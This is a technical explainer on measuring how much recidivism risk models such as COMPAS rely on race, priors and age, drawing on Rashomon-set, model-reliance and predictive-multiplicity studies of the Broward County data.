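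### Race and priors in the Broward data

Dong and Rudin applied their method to ProPublica's two-year file of 7,214 Broward defendants. They predicted recidivism from six yes-or-no inputs. Five were whether the person was under 20, was Black, was male, had any prior crimes and had any juvenile crimes. The sixth was about the current charge.

They began with logistic regression. After finding the best model, they drew random sets of weights around it and discarded those whose loss was over the limit. They fitted an ellipsoid to the remaining weights, drew new ones from a slightly larger ellipsoid and repeated the process until the shape stopped changing.

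Among the good logistic models, reliance on race ranged from 1 to about 1.05, and reliance on priors from 1 to about 1.13. Age had about the same upper limit as race, and gender had the lowest upper limit of the four inputs that Dong and Rudin plotted. Some good models did not rely on race at all, and a few did not rely on priors either.

Race and priors could partly replace each other. Models with a ratio close to 1.05 for race had ratios between about 1.025 and 1.075 for priors, while models with a ratio close to 1.13 for priors relied less on race. The edge of the plot sloped slightly downward, so at the limit of the tolerance, a model that relied less on priors had to rely more on race. Dong and Rudin found no such trade-off between priors and age.

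They then repeated the analysis for decision trees that used at most four inputs. Four yes-or-no inputs divide people into at most 16 groups, and the best tree gives each group the label that is right for most of its members. Other good trees reverse the label of groups in which the two outcomes are nearly tied. Reversing one label can abruptly change how much a tree relies on an input, so the points formed clusters. Priors were again the most important input, and trees that relied more on them tended to rely less on race, but gender mattered more than age.

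The experiment shows that an accurate forecast of rearrest in this file did not need race. The exact limits of the ranges are less certain, because Dong and Rudin do not state the tolerance they used, and a wider one would widen every range. The inputs are also crude, since a person with one prior offence counts the same as a person with twenty. The age input only separates teenagers from everyone else, which may be why age looks weak here even though other researchers have predicted recidivism well from little more than age and past crimes. The file also overstates the rearrest rate.

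The results also don't settle the dispute over ProPublica's regression. Dong and Rudin object that another model might explain the COMPAS scores equally well without race, but their own models predict recidivism rather than the scores. Fisher and colleagues did model the scores.

An agency would mainly use the cloud to choose a model. Dong and Rudin advise using a model that relies on neither race nor gender if the Rashomon set contains one, and accepting the small loss of accuracy. They demonstrate such a choice on survey data about coffee-shop coupons, where they distrusted one input. The good model that relied least on that input had a ratio of 1.06 for it, compared with 1.10 for the most accurate model. Its loss was about 3 percent higher, and it relied slightly more on several other inputs.

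### How stable the ranges are

Dong and Rudin's 2020 experiment used one sample of defendants. Another sample might give different ranges, as Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) found with simulated data in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*. They made 500 new versions of a dataset of 124 cases by drawing cases at random with replacement. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured reliance on one input as a difference, so that 0 means no reliance, and found a range of −0.1 to 0.33 in one version and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first version that good models can ignore the input, but from the second that they all need it. The Broward file is almost sixty times as large, so its ranges should be steadier, but the test takes little enough computation to be worth running.

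Donnelly and colleagues address this by combining results across resampled files. For each file, they find all the good models and calculate what share of them rely on an input less than a given amount. They then average these shares over the files. The result might be that 70 percent of good models hardly rely on race. According to their error bound, 738 resampled files are enough to estimate such a share to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. In simulations with a known right answer, the resulting intervals contained it 95 percent of the time, while every other method tested almost always missed it for at least one input.

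They tested the method on simulations and HIV data, not on recidivism data. Developers do not pick models at random, so if 70 percent of good models ignore race, an agency does not necessarily have a 70 percent chance of getting one that does. Such shares can also mislead because near-duplicate trees can dominate the count.

Counting models is still useful because a range doesn't show how common its extremes are. Two inputs can have the same range even if one appears in nearly every good model and the other in only a few. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) covers 2,003 good rule sets (models made of if-then rules) for the COMPAS data. It reports the lowest and highest reliance on each input and how many rule sets use that input. A sample of 400 rule sets gave almost the same frequencies as the full set.

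Xin and colleagues listed every good sparse tree for the COMPAS data at a 5 percent tolerance. They also found a high upper limit on how much these trees relied on inputs based on prior offences. They could generally estimate the range of reliance well from 1 or 5 percent of the trees.

A single model is a much less reliable guide to which inputs matter than a large set of models. Arslan and colleagues ranked inputs by importance using only the best tree, then the best 100 and then the best 10,000. The ranking from 100 trees was close to the one from 10,000 on 17 datasets, while the ranking from the single best tree was close on only five.

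Results for one kind of model may not hold for another. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) compared a mixed set of good models for the COMPAS data, including boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regressions, with a set of sparse decision trees. They scaled importance so that each model's most important input had a value of 1. For one yes-or-no input based on the number of priors, most of the sparse trees had values near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set had values between 0.25 and 0.6. A tree with a value near 0 may still use the person's record, because the data file turns the number of priors into more than one yes-or-no input, and a tree that uses one of them gains less from the others.

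Missing inputs are a known problem with the Broward file and are harder to deal with. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* derives bounds on reliance that allow for them. To use these bounds, the analyst has to assume how inaccurate the correct model for people with a given value of the missing input could be when applied to everybody in the file. The analyst also has to assume how much reliance could differ between those people and everybody else.

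In a credit dataset, every good model relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies, and the best model was 71 percent accurate. But when the researchers allowed for missing inputs, and so included models that were only 68 percent accurate, some of the models did not rely on the score. The method also worked on partly simulated versions of four datasets, including COMPAS, where its limits contained the true reliance more often than the target of 80 percent. In those tests, however, the researchers knew the correct values for both assumptions, and an agency would have to guess them.

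In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) suggest reporting only what all good models agree on. If some models rank race above priors and others rank priors above race, the analyst leaves the two unranked. Laberge and colleagues developed this rule for explaining individual predictions, but it also suits model reliance. In the invented example, an analyst could report that priors matter more than race, because the lowest ratio for priors is 1.16 and the highest for race is 1.07. The analyst could not report this for Dong and Rudin's logistic models, because some with a ratio near 1.05 for race had a lower ratio for priors.

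### Impossible people and shared credit

All these refinements depend on a basic measure of reliance. The usual one scrambles a variable's values across defendants, which can create people who could hardly exist. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the example of a defendant with the youngest age in a file and the largest number of prior arrests. The training data contain no such person, so the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary, yet any resulting error adds to its measured reliance on priors.

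Mase and colleagues illustrate the problem with three yes-or-no inputs, which have eight combinations. Suppose one combination never occurs in real people, and a model predicts 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. Every real person gets a 0, so none of the inputs affects anyone's prediction. Scrambling the inputs can still produce the impossible combination and make them look important.

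They therefore regard scrambling as a "one way diagnostic". If the loss barely changes, the model probably makes little use of the input. But a large rise could mean either that the model relies on the input or that it predicts badly for combinations of inputs that no real person has. This is a bigger problem for prior offences than for race, because a person with the same age and record but a different race usually could exist. It probably matters little in Dong and Rudin's experiment, where few combinations of the six yes-or-no inputs are impossible.

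Even a low result can be misleading if a vendor has designed the model to pass. Mase and colleagues cite an attack on two other popular explanation methods, which also mix values from different people. The attacker builds a model that treats real people unfairly but behaves harmlessly on the artificial people created by this mixing, so the model appears fair under both methods.

Even with an honest vendor, correlated inputs can make a model's reliance on a factor look too small, because that reliance is split between them. Suppose a file records the number of priors twice, in identical police and court columns, and a model gives each a weight of 0.2. Its predictions are the same as those of Model A, which gives a single column a weight of 0.4. But scrambling one column leaves the other intact, so the ratio for each is only 1.10, compared with 1.38 for the single column. Reliance on race and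 on a close proxy, such as neighbourhood in a segregated city, can be understated in the same way. Scrambling related columns together, which Fisher and colleagues' definition allows, corrects this and brings the ratio in this example back to 1.38.

Fisher and colleagues also describe conditional reliance, which measures how much a model relies on information in one input that the other inputs don't provide. To measure it for race, an analyst swaps race only between people who match on the other inputs. This avoids most impossible combinations of inputs. In the invented example, matching on priors lowers Model C's ratio for race from 1.07 to about 1.03, assuming the variables are linearly related.

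The lower number measures something different from the ordinary ratio. If a person's neighbourhood always revealed their race, swapping race between people from the same neighbourhood would change nothing, and the conditional ratio would be 1 however much weight the model gave to race. Conditional reliance is useful to an agency deciding whether race adds anything to the inputs it already has, but a defendant who wants to know whether a model used race needs the ordinary ratio.

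Neither measure assigns any credit to race in Model A, since the model doesn't use race. Mase and colleagues propose a measure that can, called Cohort Shapley, which compares only real people. It starts with the average score of everyone in the data, then narrows the group to people who resemble a particular defendant on one characteristic, then on another, and records how much the average changes at each step. The credit for a characteristic is the average change from narrowing on it, taken over every possible order.

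For a defendant in the racial group with more recorded priors, narrowing to that group first raises the average score under Model A by 0.24. If the analyst narrows by priors first, race has no further effect. Race therefore receives the average of 0.24 and 0, which is 0.12. When Mase and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS predictions in Broward County, race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white defendant, although COMPAS does not take race as an input. Such a result reflects differences between the groups' records and other characteristics, but does not show how those differences arose.

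### When policing shapes the record

Model A moves all the weight from race to priors. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the groups' records differ. A file contains only the prior offences that police and courts recorded. If they record one group's offences more often than another's, the number of priors is a biased measure of past conduct as well as a proxy for race.

Dong and Rudin illustrate this possibility with a thought experiment in which anyone who has committed a crime before is more likely to offend again, regardless of race or age, but courts are more likely to find young or Black people guilty. Some accurate models might then rely mainly on race, some on age and some on criminal history. An analyst who found only a model that relied on race could wrongly conclude that reoffending itself depends on race.

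A model that ignores race would still inherit the bias. Suppose two people have each committed four offences, and police detect half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's. On average, the records will show two priors for the first person and one for the second, so a model that relies on priors will rate them differently for the same conduct. It can also give the same score to two people with two recorded priors each, even if one has committed four offences and the other eight.

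Suppose that, in the two-input example, both groups offend equally often and policing causes the entire difference in their recorded priors. Policing then also causes Model A's entire gap of 0.48. A model that uses priors can close the gap only by discounting the record of the more heavily policed group, which requires using race. The most accurate linear model that gives both groups the same average score has weights of −0.206 on race and 0.344 on priors.

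That model has a loss of 0.924, about 11 percent above the best, so it falls far outside the Rashomon set. But the loss compares its predictions with recorded rearrests, which come from the same policing as the priors, so the correction counts as an error. Scrambling race in this model lowers the loss, giving a ratio of 0.96, which would normally mean that the model uses race in the wrong direction.

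None of this shows how much of the difference in Broward County is due to policing. Dong and Rudin's thought experiment contains no data on enforcement, and the Broward data cannot be used to separate enforcement from conduct because the priors and rearrests both come from official records. If the groups' conduct differed as much as their records, Model A would be relying on a relevant fact, and the corrected model would understate the risk in one group. To distinguish differences in enforcement from differences in conduct, an agency needs evidence from outside the justice system's records, such as surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered. It should look at types of offence separately, since police have more discretion over whom to arrest for drug possession than for murder.

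## Inferring what a secret score such as COMPAS relies on

Outsiders can't scramble an input to COMPAS and rerun the model because they don't have its formula. Instead, they usually build a model that predicts the COMPAS score itself from the facts in the public file, and study that.

The file leaves out much of what goes into the score. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputes the common claim that COMPAS predicts risk from 137 inputs and puts the number at six. But an input can be a subscale that combines several questionnaire items. The three subscales in the violent recidivism score draw on 26 items, and Rudin and colleagues could calculate only 11 of them from public records: eight of the nine on history of violence, three of the five on noncompliance, and none on work and education.

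### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person medium or high risk rather than low. The inputs were race, sex, age group (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of priors, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether police rearrested the person within two years. The weight on being Black was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Angwin and colleagues wrote in the main article that the test had "isolated the effect of race" and that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk prediction.

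That percentage depends on which defendants one compares. It applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no priors and is not rearrested. His estimated chance of a higher-risk label is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. With five priors, the chances are 45.5 and 57.4 percent, so the Black defendant is only 26 percent more likely to get the label. A separate regression for the violent score gives baseline chances of 9.6 and 17.0 percent, the source of the article's 77 percent figure.

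The result is accurate as a description of the data. Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on a slightly different version of the data and also found a large weight on race. But a model built to imitate the scores can use race and predict them well even if the original model uses neither race nor a proxy for it.

Suppose a secret score depends only on age and gives an 8 to everyone aged 18 to 20 and a 6 to everyone aged 21 to 24. Suppose also that, among defendants under 25, 60 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants are 20 or younger. The average score in this group is then 7.2 for Black defendants and 6.8 for white defendants. An analyst who runs a regression with age recorded only as "under 25" will wrongly attribute this 0.4-point gap to race. The gap disappears when the regression uses exact ages.

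Some of the weight on race may instead come from the missing answers, such as those about work, which may be real proxies for race. ProPublica's regression can't show how much of the 0.477 weight comes from coarse age groups and how much from a proxy.

Another objection, made by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, is that ProPublica used later rearrests to explain earlier scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the regression was never meant to predict reoffending, and that the racial gap appeared with and without adjusting for rearrest. This is reasonable, because although a later arrest can't have caused the score, it can indicate a risk that already existed when COMPAS assessed the person.

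### Working out the age term first

Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with age by reconstructing that part of the formula before looking at race. They used the raw scores, which the software later converts to a scale of 1 to 10. They assumed that a raw score is a sum of separate terms, and that only the two age terms can lower it. They also assumed that for most ages the file contains somebody with no earlier arrest and the lowest possible value on every subscale. Such a person's score consists of the age terms alone, so the lowest score at each age shows how COMPAS treats age, even though many of the other answers are missing.

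The lowest scores at each age fall along a curve, although the company's guide says the formula multiplies age by a fixed weight, which should produce a straight line. The age term in the violent score drops by about 0.205 points a year until age 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until 48 and by 0.026 after that. It falls by 0.92 points between ages 18 and 24, almost as much as between 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression treated everybody under 25 alike, and Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white ones, so some of the apparent effect of race could come from age.

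Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age term from each score and fitted four kinds of model to the remainder, with and without race as an input. The table gives each model's typical error (the root mean squared error) in raw-score points.

| | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
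| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race to the imitations of COMPAS reduced their error in every case, but only by 2 or 3 percent. Because the imitations were almost as accurate without race, Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica had not shown that COMPAS depends on race. They hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account. Their conclusion about ProPublica is well supported, and it also follows from Laberge and colleagues' rule that an analyst should report only what all good models agree on.

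The hypothesis of weak dependence is less secure, because a small change in average error can hide a gap that matters to individuals. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and Black defendants score 0.22 points higher than white defendants with the same entries in the file. An imitation that doesn't use race can predict the midpoint, which is 0.11 points too low for Black defendants and 0.11 too high for white defendants. This adds only 0.0121 to the mean squared error, but it raises the linear model's typical error for the general score from 0.562 to 0.573, which is the whole difference in the table. On the reconstructed age curve for that score, 0.22 points is about the difference between a 20-year-old and a 24-year-old.

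Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of what remained after Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term. They suggest several reasons, including errors in their data, mistakes in the scores and the possibility that COMPAS relies heavily on questions they couldn't see. Such reliance would be worrying because some of those questions concern a person's economic circumstances. Rudin and colleagues included race in their analysis partly as a stand-in for the missing subscales, which they expected to be highly correlated with it. If the correlation is modest, race would add little to a model that imitates COMPAS, even if those subscales had a large effect on the score.

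### Bounds from many imitations

Fisher and colleagues imitated the violent recidivism score using data on 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They calculated model class reliance, the range of reliance across all accurate models of one kind, rather than looking for a single correct imitation. They divided five inputs into two groups, "admissible" (age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony) and "inadmissible" (race and sex), and scrambled the inputs in each group together.

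Fisher and colleagues used 500 defendants to choose the class of models, set the tolerance and fit a reference model. The models in this class predict a person's score from how closely the person resembles each of the 500, so the relationship between age and predicted score can be curved. The tolerance was 10 percent of the squared-error loss estimated on the same 500 people. The researchers then used the other 2,873 defendants to measure reliance.

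| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range among accurate imitations | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

COMPAS scores can be imitated accurately without race or sex, but not without age, priors and the type of charge. In the accurate imitation that relies most on race and sex, scrambling both raises the loss by 56 percent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none, and that they matter less than the admissible inputs. The two ranges of reliance do not overlap, which supports this ranking, but the 95 percent intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, so the ranking is less certain than the ranges alone suggest.

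The upper limit of 1.56 also covers more than race, and sex may account for much of it. In ProPublica's regression for the violent score, the weight on being female was −0.729, slightly larger in magnitude than the 0.659 weight on being Black.

To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues must also assume that at least one accurate imitation in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the file. They make the same assumption about the admissible inputs. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that an imitation has the right formula, as ProPublica did in its interpretation, but nobody can check them without access to COMPAS.

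Fisher and colleagues tested the method with the wrong kind of model by fitting straight-line models to simulated data with a curved relationship. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance about as often as intended, while a standard method had begun to fail. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer.

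The assumption is hardest to defend when the file lacks an important proxy. Suppose a secret score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one based on age and the other on answers about work, each with a variance of 1. Two racial groups of equal size are coded +1 and −1, and race has a correlation of 0.3 with the work part and none with age. The best linear imitation using only age and race has a loss of 0.91. Scrambling race raises the loss to 1.09, a ratio of 1.20, which is well within Fisher and colleagues' range. Yet the answers about work account for half of the variation in the secret score, and the groups' average scores differ by 0.6 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. An auditor who saw only the ratio could conclude that race plays a modest role and miss how much the score depends on the answers about work.

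### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who represented Northpointe, published a reply to Rudin and colleagues in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers it. Jackson and Mendoza argue that the guide gives practitioners a "clearly informal description" of the violent score, and that the transformation of variables is beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues point out that the description is an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily take it literally. Northpointe's reply suggests that Rudin and colleagues were right about the curve, since the company defends leaving transformations out of the guide and does not insist on a straight line.

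Jackson and Mendoza also object that Rudin and colleagues removed age from their imitations but kept age at first arrest, which is correlated with it. An imitation without age might therefore have done well because age at first arrest still gave it some information about age. Rudin and colleagues answer that they looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The most consequential correction came from Jackson and Mendoza, who explained that COMPAS measures criminal history by counting arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid their plot with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. They now think that cleaner records might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. Their earlier finding that criminal history matters little may therefore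 be partly a result of counting charges. The redone plot does not repeat the comparison with and without race, so it does not show whether the correction would change that result.

### Equal predictions and unequal errors

Flores and colleagues defend COMPAS by testing whether the same score means the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, using 5,278 people from ProPublica's file. Among people of the same age and sex, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After they also adjusted for the COMPAS score, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. In a random pair of Black defendants, one rearrested and one not, the rearrested person has the higher score about 70 percent of the time. For white defendants, the figure is 69 percent.

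This is good evidence that COMPAS predicts rearrest similarly for both groups, but it shows nothing about what the score relies on. When race helps predict rearrest, as it does here before adjusting for the score, a formula that explicitly used race could pass the same test, perhaps more easily than one that ignored it.

Flores and colleagues also criticise ProPublica for merging medium and high risk into one category, and they recalculate the error rates with two cutoffs. Counting only high risk lowers the false positive rate from 42 to 14 percent for Black defendants and from 22 to 5 percent for white defendants. They call this a "somewhat different pattern", but the Black rate rises from about twice the white rate to almost three times, as ProPublica had also found. They add that Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial.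 This criticism applies at least as much to Broward County, which used the scales before trial, as to ProPublica.

The unequal error rates are the strongest part of ProPublica's case because they do not depend on any theory about the COMPAS formula. Anyone with the risk labels and the rearrest records can count the mistakes, and the count would be the same whether COMPAS used race, a proxy for race or neither.

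For the same reason, unequal error rates are poor evidence about what COMPAS relies on. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They also argue in their preprint that, by adjusting for age and criminal history, ProPublica's regression implied that a score based only on those facts would be fair. On that view, error rates not adjusted for age and criminal history can't show that COMPAS is unfair. But a court can accept age as a reason for a higher score and still object when, among defendants who would not have reoffended, many more Black than white defendants are labelled high risk.

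### What access to the model would add

An outside audit can show how accurate a score is, how its mistakes are distributed and whether the same score means the same risk in different groups. It can also test specific claims about the formula, as Rudin and colleagues did with age. It can't determine how much weight the score gives to answers missing from the file, or whether the software calculated a particular person's score correctly.

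Rudin and colleagues found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose violence score was 1, the lowest possible. A clerk may have entered the record wrongly, or the formula may give such a record little weight. Their preprint also describes Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS assessment. He found the error afterwards but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know how the score worked.

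With the formula and everyone's answers, an auditor could recalculate each score, correct a wrong answer and see whether the risk label changes. The auditor could also break down the gap between groups exactly. If the raw score is a weighted sum, each subscale contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages on it. For example, if the work subscale had a weight of 0.2 and the groups' averages differed by 1.5 points, it would contribute 0.3 points to the gap. The auditor could also scramble that subscale to measure reliance on the work answers directly, without using race as a stand-in. The formula alone would not be enough, because the public file lacks most of the answers.

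Jackson and Mendoza write that every agency using the company's instruments already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". If so, an agency that uses COMPAS can carry out this audit with its own records instead of relying on imitations. Checking predictive accuracy can't replace the audit, because it compares scores with later conduct, and a score that relies heavily on a proxy for race can still do well. The most recent validation of COMPAS at the New Mexico jail that Severson studied, which Jackson and Mendoza carried out in 2020, was a check of this kind.

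## Counting the people whose prediction depends on the choice of model

Even a full account of what a model relies on doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would have given a defendant a different label. Two models can weigh the same facts differently and still agree about nearly everyone. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, found such a pair in the Broward data, both points systems with the same error rate. On the same scale, one adds 0.5 points for being 25 or younger and the other adds 10.3. Yet the two gave the same label to almost everyone in the training data and to everyone in the test data.

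Equally accurate models disagree about many people, which Marx and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. Measuring its extent requires comparing the models' predictions person by person, separately from measuring how much the models rely on sensitive attributes.

### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose two models each mislabel 33 of 100 people. If they mislabel the same 33, they agree about everyone, because with only two labels, two models that are both wrong about a person must give the same label. If they share no mistakes, they disagree about 66 people, since exactly one model is wrong about each. The number of disagreements is always the sum of the two models' mistakes minus twice the number of people both mislabel.

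Marx and colleagues derive from this that a model whose loss is within ε of a baseline model's loss L can disagree with the baseline about at most a share 2L + ε of people. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 11 percent if the baseline is wrong about 5 percent of people, and 67 percent if it is wrong about 33 percent. Recidivism models usually have error rates closer to 33 percent, so the limit allows a lot of disagreement between them.

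With more than two models, the choice can affect everyone's prediction. Marx and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no inputs and 100 people, 25 for each combination of answers. The outcome occurs for everyone with exactly one "yes" and for nobody else. No weighted sum with a cutoff can label all four groups correctly, and the four best models each mislabel a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 people gets a wrong label from one of the four.

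### Three measures on ten people

The table shows ten invented defendants and three models, each wrong about three people. The agency currently uses Model 1.

| Person | Rearrested? | Model 1 (in use) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | High | High | High | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | High | High | High | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High | Low | High | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | Low | High | Low | 1/3 |
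| 5 | Yes | Low | Low | High | 1/3 |
| 6 | No | Low | Low | Low | 1 |
| 7 | No | Low | Low | Low | 1 |
| 8 | No | Low | Low | High | 1/3 |
| 9 | No | High | Low | High | 1/3 |
| 10 | No | Low | High | Low | 1/3 |

Ambiguity is the share of people whose label would change under at least one other model in the set. Here it is 60 percent, because only persons 1, 2, 6 and 7 get the same label from all three models.

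Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose label would change if the agency replaced its model with one other model from the set. Switching to Model 2 changes four labels and switching to Model 3 changes two, so the discrepancy is 40 percent. Discrepancy depends on which model the agency starts with. If it used Model 2, switching to Model 3 would change six labels, because those two models are never wrong about the same person. The ambiguity of these three models is 60 percent whichever one the agency starts with.

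Self-consistency is the chance that two models drawn at random from the set give a person the same label. If a of n models label the person high risk and b label the person low risk, it equals

1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1)).

For a split of two to one, this gives 1 − 4/6, or 1/3. With many models, an even split gives a value close to 0.5, the practical minimum, and full agreement gives 1.

A defendant who wants to contest a label will care about ambiguity, while an agency thinking of replacing its model will care about discrepancy. Ambiguity ignores how many models disagree. If 999 of 1,000 models label someone high risk and one does not, that person counts as ambiguous, although the self-consistency is 0.998. Self-consistency, however, depends on how the analyst draws the models, so a set full of near-duplicate trees will look more consistent than it would with the duplicates removed.

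### Competing models for Broward County

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy for points systems that predict rearrest from 18 inputs, including age group, sex, number of priors, juvenile record and type of charge. They repeated cases with the less common outcome until both outcomes were equally frequent, and reported that this hardly affected the results. The most accurate model they found made wrong predictions for 32.7 percent of people in the training data and 33.4 percent in the test data.

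To find the discrepancy, they used integer programming to search for weights that disagree with the best model on as many people as possible, with an error rate at most 1 percentage point higher. To find the ambiguity, they searched separately, for each person in the training data, for the most accurate model that gives that person the opposite label. If that model is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous. If a search runs out of time, the solver still returns upper and lower limits for the answer.

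One model whose accuracy was within 1 point of the best model's gave different predictions for 16.8 percent of people in the training data, or about one defendant in six, and 15.1 percent in the test data. The training figure is far below the theoretical limit of about 66 percent. For 44 percent of people, at least one model within that 1-point margin gave a different label than the best model did.

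The accuracy figures give little reason to prefer either model in the cases where the two models disagree. In the training data, the best model was right in about 53 percent of these cases and the competing model in about 47 percent. The best model gives almost no weight to being 25 or younger or to whether the charge is a misdemeanour, while the competing model gives each about as much weight as it gives to sex.

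Across eight recidivism and pretrial datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In Broward's data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues report that whoever selects the model could change the label of 72.9 percent of African-American defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants. This difference does not mean that the best model treats African-American defendants more harshly, since a competing model can change a label in either direction.

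### Retraining the same kind of model

A designer who had collected slightly different past cases would have ended up with a different model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much this affects individual predictions, using a version of the COMPAS data with 6,167 people. They set some people aside as a test group, resampled the rest to make 101 training files, and trained a model on each file without race as an input. They then compared the 101 labels for each person in the test group, and repeated the procedure for ten different test groups.

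With random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, about half of the test group had a self-consistency below 0.7. For each of these people, at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter of the test group had a self-consistency of about 0.5, which means the models split almost evenly on how to label them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on the same experiment, puts this last share at about 20 percent.

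The result depends heavily on the kind of model. With logistic regression, about 23 percent of the test group had a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with 54 percent for random forests and 63 percent for single decision trees. The less stable methods were also less accurate. Average error rates were about 33 percent for logistic regression, 36 to 37 percent for random forests and 38 to 39 percent for trees. So part of the instability comes from using a poorly suited method, which an agency can avoid. Cooper and colleagues did not require their 101 models to be equally accurate, so the models are not a Rashomon set.

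Self-consistency does not use the recorded outcomes, so label bias in a test file cannot directly distort the comparison. For the same reason, self-consistency does not measure accuracy, and all 101 models can make the same wrong prediction about a person.

### Group disparities after setting unstable cases aside

Cooper and colleagues next withheld a label from anyone with a self-consistency below 0.75 and gave everyone else the majority label. At that threshold, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree for a person to get a label. They conclude that most standard datasets in fairness research, including COMPAS, are "close-to-fair" after accounting for unstable predictions. For COMPAS, they cite false positive rates that differ by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points between non-white and white people.

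The published figures do not support that conclusion for COMPAS if false positive rate has its usual meaning. A group's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them. For non-white people under logistic regression, however, the paper gives a false positive rate of 14.7 percent, a false negative rate of 18.3 percent and an overall error rate of 33.0 percent, which is the sum of the other two. Those two figures must therefore be shares of the whole group, rather than shares of the people who did not reoffend and of those who did.

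The paper's other figures are enough to convert these shares into error rates. The share of a group that reoffended equals the share labelled as future reoffenders, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For non-white people this is 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3, or 48.9 percent. Dividing 14.7 by the 51.1 percent who did not reoffend gives a false positive rate of about 29 percent. The last two rows of the table come from this conversion.

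| Logistic regression | Non-white, everyone | White, everyone | Non-white, stable cases | White, stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 33.0% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 29.0% |
| Labelled as future reoffenders | 45.3% | 30.8% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| False positives, share of the group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 53% | 34% | 55% |

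Setting the unstable cases aside makes the remaining labels more accurate for both groups but widens the gaps between the groups. The gap in false positive rates grows from about 8 to 9 percentage points, the gap in false negative rates from about 16 to 21, and the gap in the share labelled as future reoffenders from 14.5 to 18.7.

Cooper and colleagues' narrower finding, that individual models had very different error rates by group, is more secure. A study that compares two groups using only a few models may therefore be measuring differences that arose by chance in training. The models' predictions were almost equally unstable for non-white and white people in the COMPAS data, but in a dataset on income they were noticeably less consistent for men than for women.

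### Risk probabilities

Many scores report a probability or a rank instead of a yes-or-no label, and models that assign identical labels can still assign different probabilities. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) built two models with almost the same performance and identical labels for all 400 cases. For one case, the first model predicted a risk of 9.3 percent and the second predicted 40 percent. Both figures are below a threshold of 50 percent, but a judge who saw the probabilities might treat a person with the lower figure very differently from a person with the higher one.

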